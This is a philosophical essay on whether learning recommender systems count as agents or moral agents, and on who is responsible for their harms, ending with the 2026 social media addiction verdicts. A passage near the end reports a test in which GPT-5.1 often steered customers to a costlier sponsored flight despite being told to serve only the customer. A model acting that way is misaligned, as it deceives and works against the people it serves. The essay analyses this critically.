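The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. The user does roughly the same, but with a different utility function. Suppose a user has a 50% chance of watching a repair tutorial, for 8 minutes, and a 40% chance of watching a prank compilation, for 20 minutes. The expected watch time is 0.5 × 8 = 4 minutes for the tutorial and 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes for the compilation, so a recommender that maximizes watch time shows the compilation. If watching the tutorial is worth 6 to the user and watching the compilation is worth 1, the expected value to the user is 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the tutorial and 0.4 ×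 1 = 0.4 for the compilation.

The designer chooses the program's utility function and keeps it fixed, while the model can change with experience. Like a person, the program can rely on shortcuts that have worked before instead of considering every outcome.

Burr and colleagues classify the program's influence by the part of the user's own calculation that it affects:

- Coercion takes options away or attaches conditions to them. A user who needs some information can't reach it without sitting through a promotional video.
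- Deception makes an option look better than it is. A clickbait headline gets the click, but the page doesn't contain what the headline promised.
- Trading raises both utilities. A hotel site asks whether location or price matters more to a traveller, then lists rooms to match and earns a booking.
- Nudging leaves the options and payoffs alone and works on habits and biases. A fitness tracker sends a bedtime reminder at the moment when its owner is most likely to act on it.
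- Second-order effects change the user's later calculations. Someone whose feed carries one side of an argument may come to believe that everybody agrees (a change in P), and someone who gets an unpredictable reward at each refresh may come to crave it (a change in U).

Much of this can happen without an agent. An unskippable advertisement works just as well under a fixed rule written by a programmer, and in the clickbait case the deception comes from the person who wrote the headline. Learning matters when software is used to find which kinds of pressure work on which people. Burr and colleagues cite studies of 3.5 million people in which messages matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. They add that most companies were not using such fine-grained methods.

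A program that learns from clicks may also learn the wrong thing. In a 2012 experiment that Burr and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on the headlines that readers of news sites clicked most. The model rated the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun as more appealing to the BBC's audience than the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such programs learn what people can't resist. People may also choose a news source partly because they trust it, and clicks on headlines don't measure trust.

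### Does treating it as an agent help predict it?

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can predict from its physics or from its design, as when someone looks at an alarm clock and expects it to ring at the time it is set for. When neither is practical, one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations.

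On Dennett's view, a thing counts as an agent only if the intentional stance, which attributes beliefs and desires to it, helps predict what it does. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. The stance does help with a chess computer. Few people could trace its workings in time to predict its move, but they can correctly predict that it won't take the knight because it would lose its rook. Dennett says that anyone may adopt the stance or decline to, but whether it works is an objective fact.

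The video recommender is more like the chess computer. Nobody could predict tonight's list by reading the network's numerical settings, but assuming that it wants watch time and believes this person will sit through long cooking videos allows a decent guess. The stance would also have helped with the simulated feed that showed left-wing users right-wing articles first. An observer who knew how users would react could have predicted that opening by assuming that the software wanted clicks over the whole session, but not by assuming that it shows people what they like. The stance isn't needed for a chart of the week's ten most-watched videos, because "it sorts by views" already predicts the chart perfectly.

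Dennett also gives a reason not to read much into a recommender's beliefs. The mechanism that controls a thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so a thermostat hardly has beliefs about heat. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which suggests to each user what similar users preferred. Burr and colleagues point out that this method needs no information about the items' content. Engineers could replace the videos with kettles and the program would work the same way. At most, such a recommender has something like beliefs about which users go with which items, but not about a video's subject, such as cooking.

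The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that people should stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

If we judge a system only by what it does, we can mistake luck for purpose. A rock, for example, may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

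Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to find out, it will head left.

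The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by changing the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

The same procedure shows that watch time is the recommender's goal but a means for the company that operates it. Suppose advertisers began to pay far more for short videos than for long ones. The recommender would go on maximising watch time, even if this lost the company money, because watch time is its reward. The company would respond by changing the reward.

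Awkwardly, software that has finished training often fails the test on its own. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most software trained by reinforcement learning is likewise an agent only in combination with its training process. If viewers suddenly began to avoid videos with faces on the cover, a recommender that is no longer being trained would keep recommending them, while a retrained one would stop.

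The distinction is less clear in practice. A network whose weights are fixed can still take the evening's clicks as input and switch from recommending cooking videos to chess videos when the user ignores the cooking ones. Kenton and colleagues say only that a trained network won't "in general" be an agent.

The test is most useful for distinguishing effects a system pursues from effects it merely has. If angry commentaries stopped changing users' tastes, the planner that shows them to get later clicks would choose differently after retraining, but the ranker that accounts only for the next click would make the same choices as before.

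Kenton and colleagues use this reasoning to question a proposed safeguard. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not increase the reward. But engineers usually build such a model from past users' clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If those people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and the recommender would learn different choices. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, the recommender therefore still influences opinions in a goal-directed way. The safeguard might work if engineers derived the predictions by another method.

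### Acting without understanding

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, sets a lower bar for agency, arguing that ChatGPT and similar systems can act successfully without needing to understand anything. Software trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to have different or better effects, which a sea wave can't.

The recommender fits this description at least as well as ChatGPT does. It gets people to watch cooking videos without understanding what cooking is. Some of the blunders Floridi cites, such as ChatGPT's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter", are out of date, but the description of the recommender doesn't depend on them. Floridi denies that these systems think or understand, however well they perform, whereas Dennett holds that a system that acted well in enough different situations would have beliefs in the full sense.

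Some philosophers think this kind of account assumes too much. Wong (2025) complains that many writers, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act and never ask how. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes defining an agent more narrowly, as something that things can be "up to". In one sense the next video is up to the recommender, because nobody at the company picks it, but the company has decided what makes one video better than another.

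The accounts diverge most over a network that has stopped learning.

| Account | Frozen after training | Still learning from users |
|---|---|---|
| Burr and colleagues | No, because it no longer updates its model | Yes |
| Dennett | Yes, as long as treating it as an agent predicts what it does | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Generally no | Yes, if the training process counts as part of it |
| Floridi | Doubtful, because it can no longer improve | Yes |

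A recommender that keeps learning therefore passes all four tests, though passing doesn't require much.

### Agents that don't look like agents

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes systems by the degree to which they have each of eight properties, rather than asking whether they are agents. Crook scores the same kind of video recommender roughly as follows.

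| Property | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about particular results in varied conditions | High |
| Structural coherence | Has parts that work together | High, because engineers train the whole network for one objective |
| Learning | Changes with experience | Fairly high, though it needs more data than an animal does |
| Flexibility | Behaves differently in different contexts | Moderate to high, though it can't invent new kinds of action |
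| Autonomy | Starts actions without a prompt | Low to moderate, because it waits for the user |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate: it can plan a sequence but has no lasting memory |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Has a body in physical surroundings | Very low |

The scores are rough estimates and would change with the product. For instance, if the software also decided when to send notifications, its autonomy score would be higher.

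Crook then defines a system as adversarial to a person when it behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on the person acting against their higher-order goals. These are goals that people choose on reflection, such as staying healthy or building a career. People act against such a goal when they do something that makes achieving it less likely than a reasonable alternative would. A system can meet this definition without malice and without any record of people's goals. The same recommender can be adversarial to a student who meant to revise and harmless to a pensioner who wanted an evening of films.

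This definition is so broad that, oddly, it makes a bakery adversarial to dieters if its revenue depends partly on them breaking their diets. It's also unclear when a measure "depends" on self-defeating behaviour, because a minute of watch time counts the same whether or not the viewer had something better to do. One could make the condition more precise by asking how much watch time the platform would lose if its users kept to their plans.

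Crook's main claim is that people fail to guard against recommender systems because they don't readily recognise them as agents, and so slip into habits that defeat their own aims. A runner who meets a growling dog sees the threat and slows down or takes another path. People recognise agents largely by their bodies, self-propelled movement, visible goals and continuity over time, and a recommender shows little of this. Yet it learns, responds flexibly and steadily pursues a goal, and these traits make an agent hard to deal with.

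A user's failure to recognise a system as an agent can explain a harm only if four conditions are met. The user must suffer the harm by acting against their higher-order goals, and the system must be adversarial. It must also be true that the harm would have been smaller if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities, and that it would have been smaller if the user had recognised the system as an agent. Crook thinks digital addiction plausibly meets all four conditions but calls the one about recognition the most contentious. The evidence for that condition comes from studies in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, and Crook calls this evidence "merely suggestive".

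Other evidence for Crook's view is mixed. X users thought their feeds matched their values better than the feeds actually did, as one would expect of people who aren't on their guard. But in the experiment with daily time limits, people paid for help to control their use, so many evidently knew they had a problem and couldn't solve it by being careful. Companion apps are even harder for Crook to explain. Their chatbots talk like a friend or lover, yet people stay when a chatbot's farewell makes them curious. Needy or coercive farewells, however, make people more inclined to quit the app. Recognising an agent may therefore help people resist crude pressure but do little against curiosity.

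Crook suggests that clear cues might make people more careful, and that the law could require them if experiments support this. A good experiment would need at least three groups of users. One would see the ordinary feed, the second would see the feed with a notice that a program is learning from them in pursuit of a goal, and the third would see it with a notice that the company earns more when they stay. If only the notice about money changed people's behaviour, they had been overlooking a conflict of interest, and whether the software resembled an agent would matter much less.

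### Is the company the agent?

According to the opposing view, a recommender is a tool and the agent is the company that runs it. X's engineers set its recommender's weights and change them when they dislike the results. Facebook's staff cut the weight on the angry emoji to zero. *The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023), a reply to Floridi, objects that ChatGPT doesn't improve in a self-directed way, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct it. Companies monitor and direct social media feeds in the same way.

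Calling a company an agent is much less controversial than calling a recommender system one. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the corporation as legal theory's standard example of an artificial person, and Kenton and colleagues' first example of an agent is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. Facebook easily meets their test for agency, because it overhauled its ranking after comments and reshares fell in 2017.

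Timaite and Castelle (2025) add in *Agents Without Agency* that persuading the public that AI models are "agentic" can shift blame from companies and developers to opaque networks. Companies may therefore have an incentive to encourage the idea. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the word is accurate.

Recommender systems are hard to describe as tools when they develop methods that nobody chose, which a hammer can't do. X, for example, chose to favour replies, but its software learned to get them through provocation, as the company's former head of product acknowledged.

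The company and the software can both be agents, depending on how much detail the description includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of actor-critic software, in which one component picks actions and another estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram of the software contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent, and both are accurate. The choice of variables also affects what looks like a goal. In a diagram that leaves out revenue, watch time would look like the company's final aim. Treating the software as the agent is useful for explaining why one video outranked another, but explaining why the platform rewards watch time at all requires looking at the company.

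### What does "agent" explain that "optimiser" doesn't?

An optimiser is anything that pushes some quantity up or down. If a hotel site ranks rooms by a fixed formula that includes its commission, calling the software an optimiser is enough. Calling it an agent adds nothing, because anyone with the formula and the figures can work out the ranking and what it costs the traveller.

The word "agent" adds more when the software and its users are both changing. Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target states. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which is its surroundings. If a platform's users all ended up watching the same ten channels, "the system optimises watch time" would be true whether the software had steered them there or had only followed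 their clicks. The causal test can distinguish these cases, just as it distinguishes the planner from the ranker that looks only at the next click.

Calling a system an agent also implies a prediction about how it will behave. When a platform bans one kind of clickbait, a recommender with a fixed formula moves the next item up the list. One that keeps learning to increase watch time will probably find something else that holds people's attention, because it adapts to the effects of its choices. Many engineers would expect the same of an "optimiser" that learns from people's reactions, so for them "agent" and "optimiser" would mean almost the same thing.

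Most other people, though, also associate "agent" with the ability to consider one's reasons and decide against them. By Crook's scores, a recommender has almost none of that ability.

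## Can something be an agent without being a moral agent?

A dog that takes a sausage from a plate is an agent in the minimal sense. It sees the sausage, wants it and finds a way to reach it. Its owner may scold it, but few people would say that the dog has acted immorally. A moral agent can itself do right or wrong and, on most accounts, can fairly be blamed for what it does.

Brey (2014) finds three features in the usual definitions of a moral agent. Moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, people expect them to meet moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do. The last two features depend on the first, since it would be pointless to expect moral conduct from something that can't tell right from wrong.

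Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* divides the ability required for moral agency into free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, for example, doesn't freely choose what he does next. Knowing right from wrong requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and to apply it in clear cases.

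In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) puts more weight on reasons. Suppose the quick way home would injure a bystander and a slower way would not. A moral agent has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and choose its route on that basis. It also needs some understanding of why injuring people is wrong.

Semler points out that toddlers can act but lack moral concepts. A toddler may push another child over to get a toy without any idea that this is unfair. Himma says much the same of dogs, which perform acts (unlike trees, which only grow leaves) but can't deliberate about reasons. So even leaving software aside, some agents aren't moral agents. Dogs and toddlers also have feelings, so feelings aren't enough for moral agency, though they might still be necessary.

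### Moral agency without a mind

Philosophers disagree about whether animals can be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that animals, organisations and some software can be moral agents, even without free will or mental states. Floridi (2013) develops the argument in *The Ethics of Information*.

It begins with the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that a description takes into account. Whether something is an agent depends on this choice. If we record only whether a thing changes its surroundings, then a woman called Alice and an earthquake are both agents. To exclude earthquakes, Floridi adds detail until the description contains three criteria:

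- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings act on each other. A video recommender takes in clicks and puts out videos.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its own state without an immediate prompt. A recommender that updates its estimates overnight does this.
- **Adaptability:** experience can change the rules by which the system changes state. After a week of clicks, the recommender may respond differently to the same click.

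This is a weaker kind of autonomy than the one on which Crook scored recommenders low to moderate.

An agent that meets the three criteria is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or evil. Burr and colleagues observe that recommenders meet this definition, but take no position on whether it is right.

Floridi and Sanders judge such an agent by a threshold on features that an observer can measure. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose a video platform lets users set a bedtime, and the threshold allows two more recommendations after that. A recommender that keeps to the limit in 999 sessions but makes five late recommendations in the thousandth is evil by this rule. Most people would fail an equally strict test. A more serious difficulty is that the recommender didn't choose the threshold and can't question it,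 so whoever sets the threshold is making the moral judgement.

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, and responsible only if it also has the right mental states. They can therefore call software accountable for a harm without concluding that anyone should blame it. Floridi gives the example of parents whose adult son becomes a serial killer. People may hold the parents responsible for how he turned out, but he is accountable for the murders, and he goes to prison. In the same way, engineers remain responsible for what they design even when the software is accountable for a harm.

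The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A moral agent is an interactive, autonomous and adaptable system that can cause moral good or evil.
2. A recommender that learns from its users is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
3. It can cause moral good or evil, for example by showing fraudulent advertisements to people who are likely to fall for them.
4. Therefore it is a moral agent, although it has no mind.

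Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can be accountable without being responsible, because identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as a proper target for praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders (2004) had argued that this view confuses identifying a moral agent with evaluating it, but Véliz answers that morality is inherently about evaluation.

Much of this disagreement is about the term "moral agent". Both sides accept that software can cause harm and that blaming it would be a mistake. Once we know that a recommender is an agent, that it harms people and that it isn't to blame, calling it a "moral agent" in Floridi and Sanders's sense adds no information. Floridi's aim of having ethics cover harms that arise from many interactions without any one person intending them is a good one, but researchers can study those harms without the label. Using levels of abstraction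 doesn't commit us to the label either. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to highlight differences between computers and human moral agents.

### Whose purposes does software serve?

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from a traditional account of action, in which an agent's mental states cause it to do something that affects someone it can help or harm. Computers meet every condition except having mental states. Johnson stresses one mental state, an "intending to act". Two men with a gun at hand could have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, but only one might shoot her, because he formed the intention to do so. Johnson traces this intention to the man's freedom.

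The argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent's actions come from intentions that it forms freely.
2. Computer systems don't form such intentions. Their purposes come from the people who design and use them.
3. Therefore computer systems are not moral agents.

Johnson doesn't think artefacts are morally neutral just because they aren't moral agents. A landmine may kill a child years after a war. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their purposes explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson calls such artefacts moral entities because they are parts of human actions. On this view, a program's ability to learn makes no difference. A malicious program might find better ways to break into computers than its author knew, but Johnson says "it learns as it was programmed to learn". People who release software they can't predict are taking a risk.

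Johnson's "user" is someone who uses a system to get something done. On a video platform, this fits the operator and the advertisers at least as well as the viewer. The viewer's clicks trigger the software, but the software may also harm the viewer.

The weak point in the argument is the assumption that a purpose belongs to whoever supplied it. People get many of their purposes from parents and teachers but still act on them as their own. Floridi adds that if tracing behaviour back to a designer ruled out moral agency, neuroscience might one day rule it out for humans too. Johnson also admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious" and that we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. This uncertainty is a reason to suspend judgement and doesn't support Johnson's claim that computers can never be moral agents.

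None of this makes the video recommender a moral agent. Someone brought up to run the family tobacco business can decide that selling cigarettes is wrong and leave, but a recommender that engineers have trained to increase watch time can't consider whether watch time is worth increasing. Johnson's conclusion is therefore right about recommenders, but the better reason for it is that they can't question their goals, not that the goals came from engineers.

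### Does a moral agent have to feel?

Himma thinks that both free choice and knowledge of right and wrong presuppose consciousness, mainly because of what accountability involves:

1. A moral agent is accountable, so it must make sense to praise or blame it.
2. Praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel such things as pride and shame.
3. Only conscious beings can feel pride or shame.
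4. Therefore only conscious beings can be moral agents.

The second premise is open to doubt, because people blame wrongdoers not only to make them feel bad but also to acknowledge to victims that they were wronged and to press for amends. A fraudster who feels no shame is still just as blameworthy. Himma could answer that the fraudster is at least conscious and might yet come to feel ashamed. But Semler argues that a being with no feelings could still deserve praise if it helped a stranger because helping was right, even though praise couldn't make it happy.

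Véliz's argument concerns what moral agents need to understand. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a person would in moral matters but feels nothing. Véliz compares algorithms to such zombies, although they match human behaviour in only a few tasks. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral agents can act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, one must understand what harm means to others and care about it.
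3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can do this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz says that if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, which is following an instruction. Véliz also describes software that finds customers for expensive American colleges whose degrees do little for graduates' job prospects. The software looks for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and it can't ask whether preying on them is wrong or resign in protest.

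The college software is a convincing example of something that can't act for moral reasons, but it doesn't show that a lack of feelings is why. The software can't question its objective, and feeling pain wouldn't change that, since a dog feels pain and can't question its objectives either. To test the third premise, we would need something that handles moral reasons well and feels nothing.

Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler doesn't think the zombie's not knowing how the injury felt is a good reason to deny that it is responsible. People often understand harms they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what pain is like for an octopus, but people can still understand why hurting one is wrong.

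Véliz anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have felt some pain. All of Semler's real examples involve people who feel something, and Semler acknowledges that no known being understands morality without any consciousness. Neither the third premise nor its denial has therefore been proved.

They also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally, so a being without feelings would have no reason to care. Semler answers that many philosophers now define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. By that definition, a being could want others to do well without feeling anything about it.

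Véliz also objects on practical grounds that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who designed and deployed them may escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it isn't evidence about what moral agency requires. The objection also relies on the assumption that blaming one party excuses another, but a manager and an employee can both be at fault for the same thing.

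### Companies have no feelings either

Many people already blame companies, which have no feelings of their own. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies are real agents and that talk of what they want is more than a figure of speech. Economists explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that pursue profit. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List says, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. Firms and states meet this criterion, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not, because treating them as a single agent explains nothing.

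List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A company or a robot can meet all three conditions. Moral agency requires more, but List thinks that some organisations achieve it and that artificial systems might. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List adds that the responsibility of such organisations doesn't reduce to that of their members. Comparing organisations with artificial systems can also support the opposite conclusion. List cites work by Hakli and Mäkelä, who deny that either robots or collectives are morally responsible.

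If List is right about companies, Himma and Véliz need to qualify their arguments, because a moral agent doesn't have to have feelings of its own. They could reply that the people in a company have feelings. Semler accepts that companies contain consciousness in this way, so companies don't show that moral agency could exist with no feelings anywhere.

List's comparison supports the operator's claim to moral agency much more than the recommender's. When Facebook staff proposed removing the boost for posts likely to be reshared through long chains, they gave the company a moral reason, which it weighed against engagement and acted on the result. Whether or not it decided well, the company could consider that reason, while the ranking software could only apply the weights it had. The comparison answers the objection that software can't be a moral agent because it isn't human, but a recommender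 still can't consider reasons.

List argues that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take over liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for "moral" AI is too onerous, because such AI is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

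### Language models that discuss right and wrong

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. That claim is harder to defend now that shops and booking sites use language models to advise customers. A customer can tell a chatbot that a loan would leave nothing for rent, and the chatbot may change its advice and explain why. Véliz could still say that the customer's words are just more input. But the chatbot plainly responds to those words, so the disagreement is then about whether it understands them.

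For moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of testable abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of them requires consciousness, and language models can produce text that shows all three. But Semler doubts that using moral words accurately is enough, because someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it. A moral agent's reasons must also control what it does.

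Wu and colleagues used sponsored flights to test how models handle conflicts of interest, but the results also offer some evidence about control. In the main test, Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking never recommended the more expensive sponsored flight, even though the booking site had told it to favour sponsors. A video recommender built to maximise watch time can't disregard that goal in this way. But the same Claude model often brought up the sponsored flight after customers had chosen the cheaper one, and GPT-5.1 often pushed the more expensive flight even when told to act only in the customer's interest.

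These lapses don't by themselves rule out moral agency. Human advisers hide commissions too, and we blame them because we assume they could have acted on the reasons against doing so. With a language model, we don't know whether the reasons it gives influenced its recommendation. Researchers could learn more by changing a morally relevant fact while keeping the wording as similar as possible, then changing the wording but not the facts. If the wording affected recommendations more than the facts did, that would be evidence against moral control. The models' greater restraint with customers who seemed poor suggests some sensitivity to harm, but the flight tests didn't separate wealth from urgency or include the most advanced models of late 2026.

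The accounts differ on how much language models change the answer. Floridi and Sanders don't require moral conversation, so a model's fluency makes no difference on their account. For Himma and Véliz, fluency isn't enough without consciousness, and Johnson would trace the model's apparent scruples to the people who trained it. Fluency does matter for Semler, because it may be a sign of abilities that recommenders plainly lack, but Semler still thinks there is "a long road ahead" before anyone builds an artificial moral agent.

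### Which views fit together?

One can consistently hold that a video recommender is an agent but not a moral agent, and that the company running it is a moral agent. This view assumes that moral agents must respond to moral reasons but need not have feelings of their own. It also fits today's recommenders best, because they pursue goals that they can't question but their operators can, and sometimes do.

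Someone who thinks every moral agent must itself be conscious can blame the people who run Meta. But they can't also call Meta itself a moral agent unless they count its members' consciousness as the company's.

Floridi and Sanders can, without contradiction, call the recommender a moral agent and refuse to blame it. But anyone who adopts their definition can no longer infer blame from moral agency, and must also accept that some animals are moral agents.

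Every account here treats moral agents as a kind of agent, so something that isn't an agent can't be a moral agent. An operator therefore can't consistently call its ranking software a mere tool when regulators ask who controls it, then call it the wrongdoer when a ranking harms someone.

Calling a recommender an agent without moral agency means accepting that it may keep finding new ways to reach its goal, as a dog may find new ways to reach food. Engineers can change its reward or limit what it can do, but this is closer to training or repair than to punishment. The software's lack of ill intent does not reduce the harm to a user who loses money because of a bad recommendation. People can still ask what the recommender's operator knew and could have done, as they would ask of the owner of a dog that bit someone.

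## Who answers for the harm?

The owner of a dog knows that dogs bite. The operator of a learning system may have little idea what it will do next. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this affects whom we can blame:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
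3. Therefore neither is responsible for what it does as a result of that learning.

Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame a machine's makers or operators for behavior they couldn't control. If the machine isn't a moral agent either, the result is a responsibility gap, a case of harm in which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

The second premise is plausible. An engineer who set a simulated feed to maximise clicks over a session probably wouldn't have guessed that it would start by showing left-wing users right-wing articles. But blame seldom depends on foreseeing the details. If a bus company writes a timetable that its drivers can meet only by speeding, it is at fault when a bus crashes, even though it didn't know which one would.

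### Three operators

Suppose a company that runs a hotel site gives its own commission a heavy weight in the ranking. The company knows this will put some travellers in worse rooms, even if it can't say which ones. Because it chose the objective, there is no gap in responsibility. The same is true if it trains its software to maximise expected income, since that objective predictably favours high commissions.

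An engagement effect is harder to foresee. When Facebook began to boost posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, it may not have expected the boost to spread false content, and Matthias's argument might excuse the early months. The argument doesn't excuse Facebook's conduct after its own tests showed that removing the boost for civic and health posts reduced the problem. From then on, Facebook knew about the effect and was deciding whether to keep it. How much blame it deserves depends on the downsides the alternative would have had.

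Blame is hardest to assign when an operator never checked its system for harm, such as an employer that buys a hiring model and doesn't look at whom it rejects. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know the dose was dangerous, but would have known after reading the latest medical journals. The doctor was at fault for not reading them, but philosophers disagree about whether that means the doctor is also to blame for the injury.

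American courts have a rough formula for how much care is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a test of the hiring model costs £20,000 and would reveal any bias. A biased model would wrongly reject 200 good applicants, who would lose £5,000 each, so L is £1 million. If the chance of bias is 5%, P × L is £50,000 and the employer ought to test. If it is 1%, P × L is £10,000 and the formula lets the employer off. An employer that has never tested doesn't know P, but researchers have found enough skewed hiring models that it can't safely assume P is close to zero.

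Ignorance also gets harder to excuse as a flaw becomes better known. The first company to use cost as a proxy for medical need had some excuse, although it could have checked whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. A company that did the same today would have almost no excuse.

The remaining case is an operator that tests for every problem it has reason to expect and still causes a harm nobody anticipated. Matthias's conclusion holds here, and blaming the operator would be unfair. But most of the harms critics attribute to commissions, engagement targets and biased data don't fit this description.

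### Many hands

Even when a harm was avoidable, it can be hard to say who should have avoided it. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

The advertiser behind the careers advertisement that reached more men than women had aimed it at both sexes. Retailers bid more for women's attention, and engineers built an auction that keeps advertisers' costs down. None of them intended to keep the advertisement from women, and each could blame the others.

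The platform is still in a different position from the rest because it designed the auction, can see all the bids, and is the only one that can change the rules. It controls how the others' individually harmless choices combine, so it has a reason to check their combined effect.

Knowledge can also be scattered inside a company. A data scientist may know about a harm but lack the authority to fix it, while the executive with that authority never reads the memo about it. Blaming the company makes sense because it decides who reports to whom. That doesn't excuse the individuals, and an executive who arranges not to be told is at fault for doing so.

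Blame can also fall on the person closest to the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. If Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, their signatures made them formally responsible for refusals they had barely looked at. They could have objected, but the people who designed the process had far more control over it.

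### The verdicts of March 2026

Unlike philosophers, a jury that awards damages has to put a figure on each party's share of the blame. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. claimed that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyer told jurors that Meta and Google had built "addiction machines", while the defence blamed a troubled home, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta, Google face first jury trial over social media addiction claims* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer also raised the scientific dispute over whether social media addiction exists.

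The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Meta's share of the total is therefore $4.2 million.

A negligence claim doesn't require proof that a company meant to harm anyone. In California, the company's carelessness must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but a company can be liable for its app even if a troubled home also contributed. But a California jury can award punitive damages only if it finds malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. The law therefore treats an operator that should have known about a danger less harshly than one that knew and carried on.

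K.G.M.'s trial was the first of more than 20 "bellwether" trials, test cases that help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. A verdict about one person can't show how many other users the platforms have harmed. In June the judge refused to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Meta and YouTube appealed in July.

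The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. That case was about enabling child exploitation on Meta's platforms, so it is weaker evidence of how juries view engagement ranking.

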